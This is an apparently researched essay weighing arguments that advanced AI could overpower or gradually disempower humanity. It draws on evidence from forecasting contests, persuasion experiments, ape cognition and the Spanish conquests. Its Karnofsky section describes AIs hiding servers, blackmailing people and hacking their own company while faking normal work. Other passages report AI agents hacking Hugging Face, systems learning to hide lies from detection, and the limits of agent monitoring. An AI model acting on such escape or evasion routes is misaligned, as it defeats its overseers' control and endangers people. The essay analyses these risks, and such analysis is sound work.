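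Readers who commented on the post also objected that an agent can control outcomes without predicting everything. A good pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where she can control it, without calculating the thirteenth bounce. People deal with the weather by building roofs and drains as well as by forecasting it. Chaos can even make control easier, because a small push at the right moment can have a large effect later.

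Another commenter pointed out that an agent steering a chaotic system has to keep correcting it, because the system will drift off course once the corrections stop. Other agents who react faster can also cancel each correction, even if they are less intelligent. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a long plan made in advance and left to run, but much less of an obstacle to an agent that can watch what happens and keep adjusting.

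### Experiments, products and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect practical limits to constrain AI long before physical limits do. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species. They expect its transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with forecasts of rapid change.

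Their reasons concern what happens after an invention. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages. Someone first invents a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn the method into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users try the products. After that, people and organisations adapt to what the products make possible. Electric motors followed this path. Factory owners who replaced one big steam engine with one big motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned whole factories around many small motors.

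People also learn many things only by trying them. A company cannot find out how its self-driving cars handle every kind of road without driving them there, and it has to go slowly because mistakes can kill people. More intelligence would help the company learn more from each trip, but the trips would still take time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the gorilla comparison measures AI against people who have no AI. Gorillas never had human tools to use against humans, but humans are unusual in their ability to use tools, including other intelligences. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help.

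The weak point in this case is that institutions mostly delay those who ask for their permission. A hospital will wait for trials before it lets software choose drug doses, but a misaligned machine would be more like a burglar with clever software, who would not wait for approval. The point about people with AI tools also helps little if the tools themselves are misaligned.

Greater intelligence would not easily remove the need for experiments. A machine that only combined known facts in new ways could perhaps plan very quickly, but one that needed undiscovered facts would have to do experiments, which take time and equipment and which people might notice. The strategies that people would find hardest to recognise depend on facts they lack, so a machine would usually need the longest to prepare them.

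Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance limits how well anyone can do in some areas, such as forecasting and persuasion, and that people already perform close to that limit. They made two testable predictions. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They also predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If these predictions are right, a machine would have little advantage in two of the abilities it would most need to steer a society.

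### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with a partner who was trying to persuade them. The discussion typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in participants' ratings with that of a control group who had only chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

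The human persuaders were skilled and had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals to use, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations.

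| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The leads come from all three experiments combined, except the last lead, which compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each individual in the first two experiments, and none did better than the AI's average.

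The coaching is especially relevant to foresight. Debaters who came back for a second round could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions, and look up what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. After two four-hour sessions, they knew how the AI won but still lost, doing about one point better than before, which could easily have been chance.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed more minds, and the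 total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

These experiments provide no evidence of a strategy that people had not thought of. Debaters have always known that it helps to have plenty of facts to hand, but they could not type them fast enough. That fits Ceglowski's doubts about a mysterious power called intelligence, but it is not very reassuring, because a machine with a large advantage in speed does not need such a power to outdo people.

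In the fourth experiment the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with people from the first three experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The people who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect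 on how much they gave this time.

The experiments have other limits. The participants had volunteered for online surveys and were talking to strangers, whereas people often take advice from someone they know. Face-to-face persuasion may also work differently. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the experiments do not show how debaters would do with AI tools or prepared answers.

The results do not strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because changing your mind about a policy is not acting against your own interests, and giving 21 pence to charity hardly is. But they do count against the reason behind the prediction, at least for persuasion in text. If the best human persuaders were already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve, the AI should not have beaten champions by four or five points.

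### Predicting world events

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Entrants whose forecasts stayed closest to the truth for longest earned the most points.

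Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. He beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. Hindustan Times also reported that the Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the contest covers only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head competitions.

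Metaculus ran a stricter comparison in the first months of 2026. It combined the forecasts of ten professional forecasters into one team and those of ten leading bots into another, and compared the teams on the same 99 questions. It hid the professionals' answers so that the bots could not copy them. On a scale where zero means the teams did equally well and negative scores mean the professionals did better, the bots scored -1.25. The 95% confidence interval ran from -4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could have been chance. In the previous comparison of this kind, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored -20.03.

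Individually, nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot. They also did better as a team on 64% of the questions, though the bots tended to win by larger margins. Narayanan and Kapoor had specifically mentioned teams of people, and on this evidence such a team was at least competitive with the bots in the spring.

Other researchers have compared AI with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments over a long period. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But the superforecasters had made no new forecasts for the benchmark since 2024, so the institute estimated how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So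 Fast* objects that the AIs are catching up with superforecasters' past performance rather than with people who are still competing. The institute acknowledged that its estimate becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

Neither side clearly beats the simpler standard of copying a prediction market's price. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price with those questions. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test had scored worse than that price, and that none had reliably beaten it.

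Some people seem to have beaten the markets with AI. One of the developers behind the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but the best results from a very large number of traders will include some lucky ones. The forecasting company FutureSearch started with $100,000 and had made 6% since June.

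*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. For forecasting, that is too strong so far, because AI has roughly caught up with trained people but has not meaningfully outperformed them. Still, the gap was large in 2025 and hard to detect a year later, so their forecasting prediction is much more likely to prove false than when they made it.

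*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before the results of 2026, describes the core of their thesis as a view of how AI and society affect each other, rather than a list of particular effects. They could therefore be wrong about both predictions and still expect change to be slow. They could point out that Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have a long political conversation, which a campaign would find hard to arrange for millions of voters. But they would have to give up the idea that people are already near the limit in these two areas, which was one of their reasons for thinking a superintelligence would gain little.

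Nobody knows how much more forecasting can improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares sport with the mostly geopolitical questions on Metaculus, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In sport, prediction markets improve on that 0.25 by only 0.04. On Metaculus, professional forecasters improve on a simple baseline by 0.13. Skill therefore makes a bigger difference in geopolitics than in sport, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the remaining error comes from ignorance and how much from chance. If AI forecasters matched the best humans and then stopped improving for years, that would be good evidence that forecasting can't get much better, but they caught up too recently for anyone to tell.

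An agent that wanted to steer events would also have to predict what would follow from each action it might take, and most forecasting contests leave out conditional questions of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, which is harder to predict than who will win the election. About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

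## The case that catastrophe needs no unforeseen strategy

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks machines could overpower humanity even if they never become much better than people at forecasting, persuasion or anything else. In his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he summarised Bostrom's case about machines vastly more capable than people, then argued that the danger does not depend on machines being that capable.

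He uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He asks readers to assume that people somehow keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and considers whether the systems would succeed. He does not argue in the post that they would want to. So he keeps the premise that the machines' aims conflict with human ones, but drops the one that they are much more intelligent than people.

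Instead of gorillas, Karnofsky imagines a very large population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They are no cleverer than people on Earth, who would still have good reason to worry.

### How many copies

Karnofsky supposes that the first human-level AI is a single system that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when the training ends, its owner can use the same computers to run a great many copies.

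To estimate how many, he adapted figures from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing such a system would need. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. If training had lasted a year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies at once for another year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves.

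Both inputs are guesses about a system that did not exist. Karnofsky's figure for the computing needed to run a copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training is about ten times the computing she expected to be available in 2036, the date he assumes. A tenfold error in either input changes the number of copies tenfold, so if Cotra's central estimate for running a copy were right, the same computers would support only 30 million. Karnofsky notes that using her central estimates throughout would give more copies than his own figures, but at a later date.

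He treats the 300 million as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could look for ways to run more copies on each one.

Companies actually run far fewer agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. Either figure is about a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's estimate. The comparison is rough, because the figures leave out the agents that Anthropic's customers run and reflect how many agents the company had a use for, rather than how many its computers could support.

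Today's agents are also less capable than the workers Karnofsky had in mind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March they had completed 23% and 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing some of the code that runs finished models. Karnofsky's calculation applies only once a copy can replace a person in all their work, and these agents can't yet.

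Even good copies might achieve less together than their number would lead us to expect. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel speeds up work on many problems, but that the gains shrink very quickly on harder ones. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. If Naam is right, the copies might struggle to invent the weapons or more efficient software that Karnofsky expects from them. Karnofsky's point about numbers would still hold, because 300 million workers do not have to think about the same problem. Each could run a different business or look for security holes in a different network.

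### From many copies to defeat

People could respond to a rebellion by switching off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a rebellion harder, and describes in an appendix how the machines might get around it.

In his main scenario, companies create the danger by putting huge numbers of AI copies to work throughout the economy, because it is profitable. The AIs perhaps operate vehicles and military drones too. They mostly behave, as people planning a revolution avoid attacks that are bound to fail. Meanwhile they look for somewhere to run servers that nobody will shut down. They might pay or blackmail people to rent property for them, or break into their own company's systems and make it look as though they were still doing their jobs. From there they could earn money, recruit more people and build weapons until AIs around the world were strong enough to act together.

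People have used all of these methods against one another, so the attack would not require a new type of action. The victims might still not guess the details, such as which official would take a bribe or which server the machines had broken into.

The most doubtful part is the cooperation between AIs. Karnofsky says in a footnote that he does not go into how they would coordinate, and suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. But cooperating is harder than exchanging messages, and he does not explain why systems built by rival companies or governments would take the same side. When critics suggest that competing AIs would keep each other in check, he answers that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That is true only if the AIs are united against people. Copies of one model might well share aims, but an American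 model and a Chinese one might not.

Carlsmith expects defenders to have AI too, including systems that do what people want, and thinks misaligned systems might have to compete with one another. He does not find this very reassuring, since no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still powerless. People could likewise lose control to machines even if those machines never stopped fighting each other.

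### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI systems never rebelled and each did what its owner asked.

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep it that way partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
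3. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
4. As these systems come to need people less, people have less influence over what the systems produce.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps cannot even secure what they need to survive.

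The economy is an example of the second step. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies grow and roast coffee because people who want coffee have wages to spend on it. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. People might remain comfortable for a time by owning shares or receiving benefits, while their share of the economy shrank. In a worse case, businesses run by AI would outbid people for land and energy.

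Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it. If AI systems wrote and spread ideas, such an ideology could survive without human followers.

Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police could be in the same position. It could prevent poverty by paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes or work.

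The rentier states are the best evidence for this part of the argument, though Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. It was a democracy before it found the oil, so strong institutions may outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to staff its army, so it doesn't show what happens when a state needs its people for almost nothing.

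Kulveit and colleagues write that people might end up like cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them, but none of the six steps depends on this comparison. They also expect that AI-run markets and laws could become too complicated for people to follow. Both passages describe how things might end, whereas in the gorilla argument the weaker side's lack of understanding is part of how it loses.

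### Warnings and resistance

If the dangers are familiar, people can watch for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy's income goes to AI, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how complicated new laws are. They admit it is hard to tell useful assistance from a harmful loss of human influence.

People can also refuse to use something unsafe. Carlsmith notes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying. He also quotes Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who thinks that if AI improves gradually, people should notice serious failures well before they become catastrophic.

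Companies already do some of this monitoring. Mint reports that every action by Anthropic's internal agents passes through an automated monitor before it takes effect. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a human. So a company can monitor agents on a large scale, but people see very little of what the agents do. The figures do not show how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

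Carlsmith gives several reasons why warnings might not be enough. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies they would detect. More capable systems may give fewer warnings, because they are better at predicting what people will catch. And people may carry on despite a clear warning. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse.

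The response to OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 supports both sides. OpenAI paused some training, and in September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. But Ghaffary reports that President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. OpenAI recorded 77% more working time on safety and alignment in September than in January, and much of the growth came after the incident. Its researchers also kept increasing their use of AI, and the median researcher's daily use of agents rose by 62% between September and October, to $2,400 at list prices.

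Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts of gradual decline almost entirely leave out opposition. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it. People who feel threatened form movements and demand new policies, possibly long before the threat arrives. He concludes that steady decline is only one of many possible futures, though conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive.

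This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, redistribution and cultural resistance at length. They argue that the more money a rule costs companies, the harder companies will try to avoid it, and that countries that hold back will fall behind those that don't. One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public opinion. But many governments eventually taxed and restricted tobacco, and smoking fell. The people who campaigned for those measures still had votes and jobs that mattered. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will have the same advantages if they resist AI early, but may lose them if they wait.

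### If people keep AI out of most jobs

Both arguments assume that people will hand a great deal of work to AI and trust it to behave, which they might not do. Carlsmith points out that if robot cleaners kept killing people's cats, hardly anyone would buy one. He is more worried about systems that pass every test and are useful enough to tempt people to use them, especially people who fear that a competitor will do so first.

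Karnofsky thinks that a world with few AIs could be even more dangerous, because plenty of computing power would be unused. Carl Shulman, another researcher, compares this unused power to dry tinder. One AI could break into some servers, make a few copies of itself and persuade a few people to help. To everyone else, this might look like an ordinary group renting servers for a trading business.

This reply makes his argument somewhat less attractive. A single AI has no advantage in numbers until it has escaped and multiplied, so it would need to be very good at hacking and hiding, which would make it much more like the exceptionally clever machine he did not want to rely on. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends even more on AI being widely used, because institutions that still needed people for most of their work would have reason to serve them.

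How much work people will hand over to AI is uncertain. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but according to Mint, Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area the company measured. An AI company is also likely to trust AI with its work sooner than a hospital or court would.

### If the comparison with gorillas fails

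If either argument works, refuting the gorilla comparison would not show that advanced AI is safe. People could understand exactly what 300 million hostile workers were doing and still lose to them, so the danger would remain even if Deutsch is right that people can understand anything a machine can. Showing that greater intelligence brings little extra power would not be enough either. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI beat champion debaters largely by writing more and faster, which is the kind of advantage Karnofsky's argument relies on.

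To show that AI does not pose these dangers, a critic would have to answer each argument separately. They could argue against Karnofsky that AIs would not share a hostile aim, or that people could keep control of the servers. They could respond to Kulveit and colleagues that people will keep enough jobs, money and votes to protect their interests.

Even a complete answer to both would cover only dangers already described. Before listing familiar ways for an AI to gain power, such as hacking and making money, Carlsmith warns that any real case would probably also involve ways that people are very poorly placed to anticipate. The gorilla comparison could still be relevant to how much risk these unanticipated ways add.

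## What gave humans power over other apes

People have existed for about 300,000 years. For nearly all of that time, their brains were about as big as ours, but as far as anyone knows, they had little influence over whether gorillas survived. Before farming, there were probably never more than a few million people, and they lived in small groups and hunted with spears. There are now about eight billion, and officials in a distant capital can allow a company to mine a forest where gorillas live. Bigger brains cannot explain this change, just as they cannot explain the Industrial Revolution.

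One explanation for humans' power over other apes is that each person thinks better than any other ape, and that the effects took a long time to appear. The other is that their power comes from cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that grow over generations because each generation learns from the last.

### Children and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tried to separate these explanations by giving the same tests to apes and preschool children. If humans have more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on every test. If humans are instead specially equipped to learn from other people, the children, who had not yet had time to learn much, should have been ahead mainly on the social tests.

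The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 from a care centre in Indonesia. Each did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total over several days. In one physical task, an experimenter hid a reward under a cup and swapped the cups around. In another, she shook two cups, and the child or ape had to work out from the rattle which one held the reward. The social tasks included following the experimenter's gaze and finding a reward she pointed at.

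| Skill | Children (% correct) | Chimpanzees (% correct) | Orangutans (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Reading goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both scored 68% on the physical tasks overall, but on the social tasks the children scored 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. By far the largest gap was in learning by watching, where the experimenter demonstrated a simple but not obvious way to solve a problem. On one physical task, using a stick to pull in a reward that was out of reach, about 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children.

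The tie on physical tasks is less exact than it looks, partly because lucky guesses raise low scores and hide differences. Guessing would sometimes give the right answer in nine of the ten physical tasks, but in only two of the six social tasks. The children were also ahead on three of the four tasks about causes, including the one with the rattling cups. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the special human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including the thoughts behind other people's actions. That ability would be closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

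Other researchers have since given the tests to more species. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) tested 13 macaques and 5 baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes. The monkeys' scores were mostly similar to the apes', although none of the monkeys could use the stick. The macaques did better than both ape species at reading goals and gaze. Ravens also did about as well as great apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*.

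Perhaps brain size matters less than people assume, or the tests don't measure whatever apes use their larger brains for. Schmitt and colleagues point out that many of the tasks come from research on child development and were designed to study skills specific to humans. If the tests barely distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that the two are equally good at thinking about the physical world.

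*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) compares research that tests apes against children with early intelligence tests. The early testers ignored differences in schooling and language, so their results seemed to show that some races and nationalities were cleverer than others. Children in a German town grow up with people who point at things and hand them things, but most captive apes do not. The apes were also older than the children. In an earlier experiment on pointing, the only two apes raised by people did about as well as the children.

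Not all of these criticisms apply equally to Herrmann's experiment. Leavens and colleagues object that the apes were in cages and the children were not. But the children in Herrmann's experiment also worked through a plastic window, although some apes had a mesh panel instead. Even if the criticisms are right, they don't show that human power comes from raw brainpower. If upbringing explains part of the gap, culture matters even more than Herrmann and colleagues thought. But upbringing can't explain all of it, because people have raised apes in their homes for decades and none has come close to the abilities of an adult human.

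Doing well on the social tasks is not enough to start a civilisation either. Dogs do better than chimpanzees on these tasks and worse on the physical ones, as Herrmann and colleagues mention, but dogs have not started a civilisation.

Apes also have traditions. Chimpanzees in some West African forests crack nuts with stones, while others with the same nuts and stones do not. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes the late primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that researchers ask for proof that apes learned such habits by imitation or teaching but never ask for the same proof about people. The complaint is fair, but researchers on both sides of the debate accept that humans are the most cultural primates. Chimpanzees today crack nuts in much the way their ancestors did, while people have advanced from stone tools to steel ones.

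### A chimpanzee who beat the students

In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa reported that young chimpanzees remembered numerals better than human adults did. They worked with three chimpanzee mothers and their three offspring. Numerals appeared in different places on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares, which the player had to touch in the order of the numerals they had replaced.

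Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* reports the scores of the most famous player, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu. With about two-thirds of a second to look at the numerals, Ayumu and a group of students were both right about 80% of the time. With only about a fifth of a second, the students' score fell to 40%, but Ayumu still scored nearly 80%.

However, Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had not. In later experiments, after practising, two people matched his accuracy and two students did substantially better. On a memory task that needs no long training, chimpanzees do about as well as seven-year-old children, according to SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*.

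Russell used the chimpanzees' supposedly better memory to argue that being ahead in one mental skill need not bring power. He is probably right, but the example is a poor one, because the chimpanzee Ayumu's lead seems to have come from practice. Ayumu also needed human culture to show what he could do, since chimpanzees did not invent numerals. His mother, Ai, was the first chimpanzee to learn to use them.

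### Knowledge that outlives people

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success mostly to what earlier generations worked out. Some of his best evidence comes from explorers who died in places where other people lived comfortably.

In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people made cakes from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers did the same without learning the whole method. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1 unless the cook prepares the fern properly. Burke and Wills ate plenty of it but grew weaker and died, probably in part from a lack of vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

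In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and the survivors did not know how to make kayaks or bows. They needed both for hunting, but failed to reinvent them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them. The survivors had the same kind of brains as their parents but lacked their knowledge.

The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when everyone foraged, every thousand years or so once most people farmed, and every fifteen years after industry took over. He thinks this growth came from a great many small improvements that different people made and shared. He therefore doubts that one team could build an AI clever enough to overtake everyone else on its own.

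If Henrich and Hanson are right, a highly intelligent machine with no inherited knowledge would be in much the same position as Burke and Wills. But training on human writing gives a language model much of what a person would need decades to read. It would still lack whatever nobody had written down, which could include the right way to prepare nardoo.

### Ngo's reply and the trouble with mice

Ngo's second species argument, set out in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), already accounts for culture. He expects people to build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans and that pursue large-scale goals on their own. If those goals conflict with human ones, he argues, the systems could gain control of humanity's future, leaving humans as the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In his view, intelligence gives humans control by letting them coordinate complex societies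 and use advanced technology, and AI would threaten that control by becoming better at both.

He answers the cultural account by saying that culture itself rests on mental abilities. A chimpanzee left in a library for its whole life would not learn to build a boat. Herrmann's experiment supports him, since the chimpanzees rarely copied even a simple solution that someone had just shown them. Intelligence may have produced human power by making culture possible, even if that power took hundreds of thousands of years to arrive.

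Ngo also thinks AI could build up knowledge much faster than people do. A person needs about twenty years to become an engineer, and most of what she knows is lost when she dies. Copies of a trained AI system, like those Karnofsky imagined, would start with all its skills and could pass on what they learn more directly than people can by talking. Engineers, or the systems themselves, could also redesign the next version, which nobody can do with the human brain.

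Copying does not create knowledge by itself. A thousand copies of Wills would have known no more about nardoo than he did, but they could have tried a thousand recipes at once and told one another which ones had left them healthy a month later. The strength of Ngo's reply therefore depends partly on how quickly AI systems could run experiments and whether people would let them.

Carlsmith's objection about mice is harder to answer, because a large advantage in intelligence can evidently bring almost no power. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams and a mouse's less than half a gram, yet chimpanzees have never decided what happens to mice. Humans do decide what happens to chimpanzees, although a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Brain weight is a crude measure of intelligence, but the gap between chimpanzees and mice is large by any reasonable measure.

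Ngo can say that humans crossed the threshold at which culture starts to accumulate and chimpanzees never did. That fits the evidence, but it changes his argument, because power would then depend on crossing a threshold rather than on the size of the gap in intelligence. Humans have already crossed the only such threshold anyone has observed. If Deutsch is right about universality, there are no others. Ngo could answer that copying and redesigning AIs would amount to another, because it would change how knowledge grows, as culture did. One known crossing is too little evidence to decide between Deutsch and Ngo.

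Humans have only limited power over mice. People breed them by the million for laboratories and have cleared them from some islands with poisoned bait, but no large city has got rid of its mice. Mice are small, eat almost anything and can produce several litters a year. A female gorilla usually has one infant about every four years and needs a forest to raise it in. The weaker side's fate therefore depends on how it lives as well as how clever its opponent is. Humans breed slowly, like gorillas, but live almost everywhere, like mice.

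### Equal minds in the Americas

The Spanish conquests in the Americas show how much power one group can gain over another without better brains. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and in 1521 he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured Atahualpa, the ruler of the Inca Empire.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that looks for historical parallels to the dangers of AI, attributes Cortés's success to modest advantages in information, coordination and willingness to use violence. It concludes from Pizarro's success that a small, "cognitively superior" system could prevail by capturing a few critical levers of power. But Pizarro had steel, horses and guns, all of which his society had taken centuries to develop or acquire. He was not cognitively superior to Atahualpa in any of the ways that humans are to gorillas.

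The few hundred Spaniards had help, too. As *Precedents for the Unprecedented* also says, Cortés allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war among people already weakened by disease. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. He recovered because the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, sheltered him and later supplied many thousands of warriors. Smallpox reached the capital that autumn and killed the ruler who had driven Cortés out.

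Smallpox may have helped the Spaniards more than anything they planned, but it was not part of their strategy. Neither they nor the Aztecs understood the disease or could have predicted where it would spread.

The Aztecs and the Incas had never seen horses or cannon, so they did not foresee the kinds of attack the Spanish could make with them. Both soon began to adapt. During the siege of Tenochtitlan, Aztec canoes lured Spanish ships onto stakes hidden under the water. In 1536 Inca forces trapped Spanish columns in mountain passes and rolled boulders down on them. People can learn to counter a weapon they had never imagined, as long as they survive the first encounters, but neither empire learned quickly enough to prevent the Spanish conquest.

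The conquests weaken the first premise because the winners did not need to be more intelligent. But they are not reassuring about AI, because machines no more intelligent than people, like those Karnofsky describes, could also look for allies among people with grievances against their governments. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to help Cortés, and Spain rewarded them with privileges, but they ended up under Spanish rule too.

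### How people harm gorillas

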